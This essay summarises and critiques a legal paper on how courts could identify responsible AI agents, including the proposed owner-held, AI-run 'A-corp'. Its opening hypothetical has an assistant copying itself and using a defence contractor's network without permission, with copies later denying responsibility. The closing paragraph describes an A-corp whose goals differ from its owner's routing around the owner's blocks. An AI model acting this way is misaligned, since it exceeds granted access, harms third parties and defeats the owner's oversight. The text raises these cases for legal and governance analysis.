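If AI agents take over the work of firms, courts will need to know which agent to hold responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant asked to speed up the internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other models. Months later, the police find that the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility.

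The law would have to answer two questions. The first, called thin identity, is which human is behind an action. The second, called thick identity, is which AI agents belong together as one lasting actor with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the actor that caused the harm. Thick identity matters most when an agent works for a long time without supervision and its owner could not have prevented the offence.

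Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. An act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The owner would give this certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited powers to other agents. French's decision structure for human corporations also relies on rules about who may act for the company, but in an A-corp software would enforce them. A court could also fine an A-corp. If one of the thousand AI copies running it broke the law, the whole company would lose money it needed for computing power.

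Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would become coherent without anyone having to work out which agents share a goal. An AI manager needs money and computing power to get whatever it wants, so it has a reason to share control only with agents that want the same thing, and to check on them. Some managers will choose badly, and their companies will waste resources and close. In the long run, the surviving A-corps should each pursue a consistent set of goals and avoid harmful acts when they would lose more than they gain.

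The incentive is plausible if managers can tell which agents share their goals. The argument from selection has the weaknesses that Winter found in Alchian's. An inefficient company can also survive if its rivals are no better. Selection might work better on A-corps than on ordinary firms, because a successful A-corp could copy its staff and methods exactly and expand quickly. But selection would favour companies that keep their resources, including those that break the law without being caught.

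Coherence can also help or harm the owner. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers. The A-corp largely solves the delegation problem if those managers want what the owner wants. Otherwise, it pursues its own goals, keeps out agents that disagree and looks for another route when the owner blocks one. A company with quarrelling departments would be less efficient, but someone inside it would be more likely to tell the owner that something was wrong.
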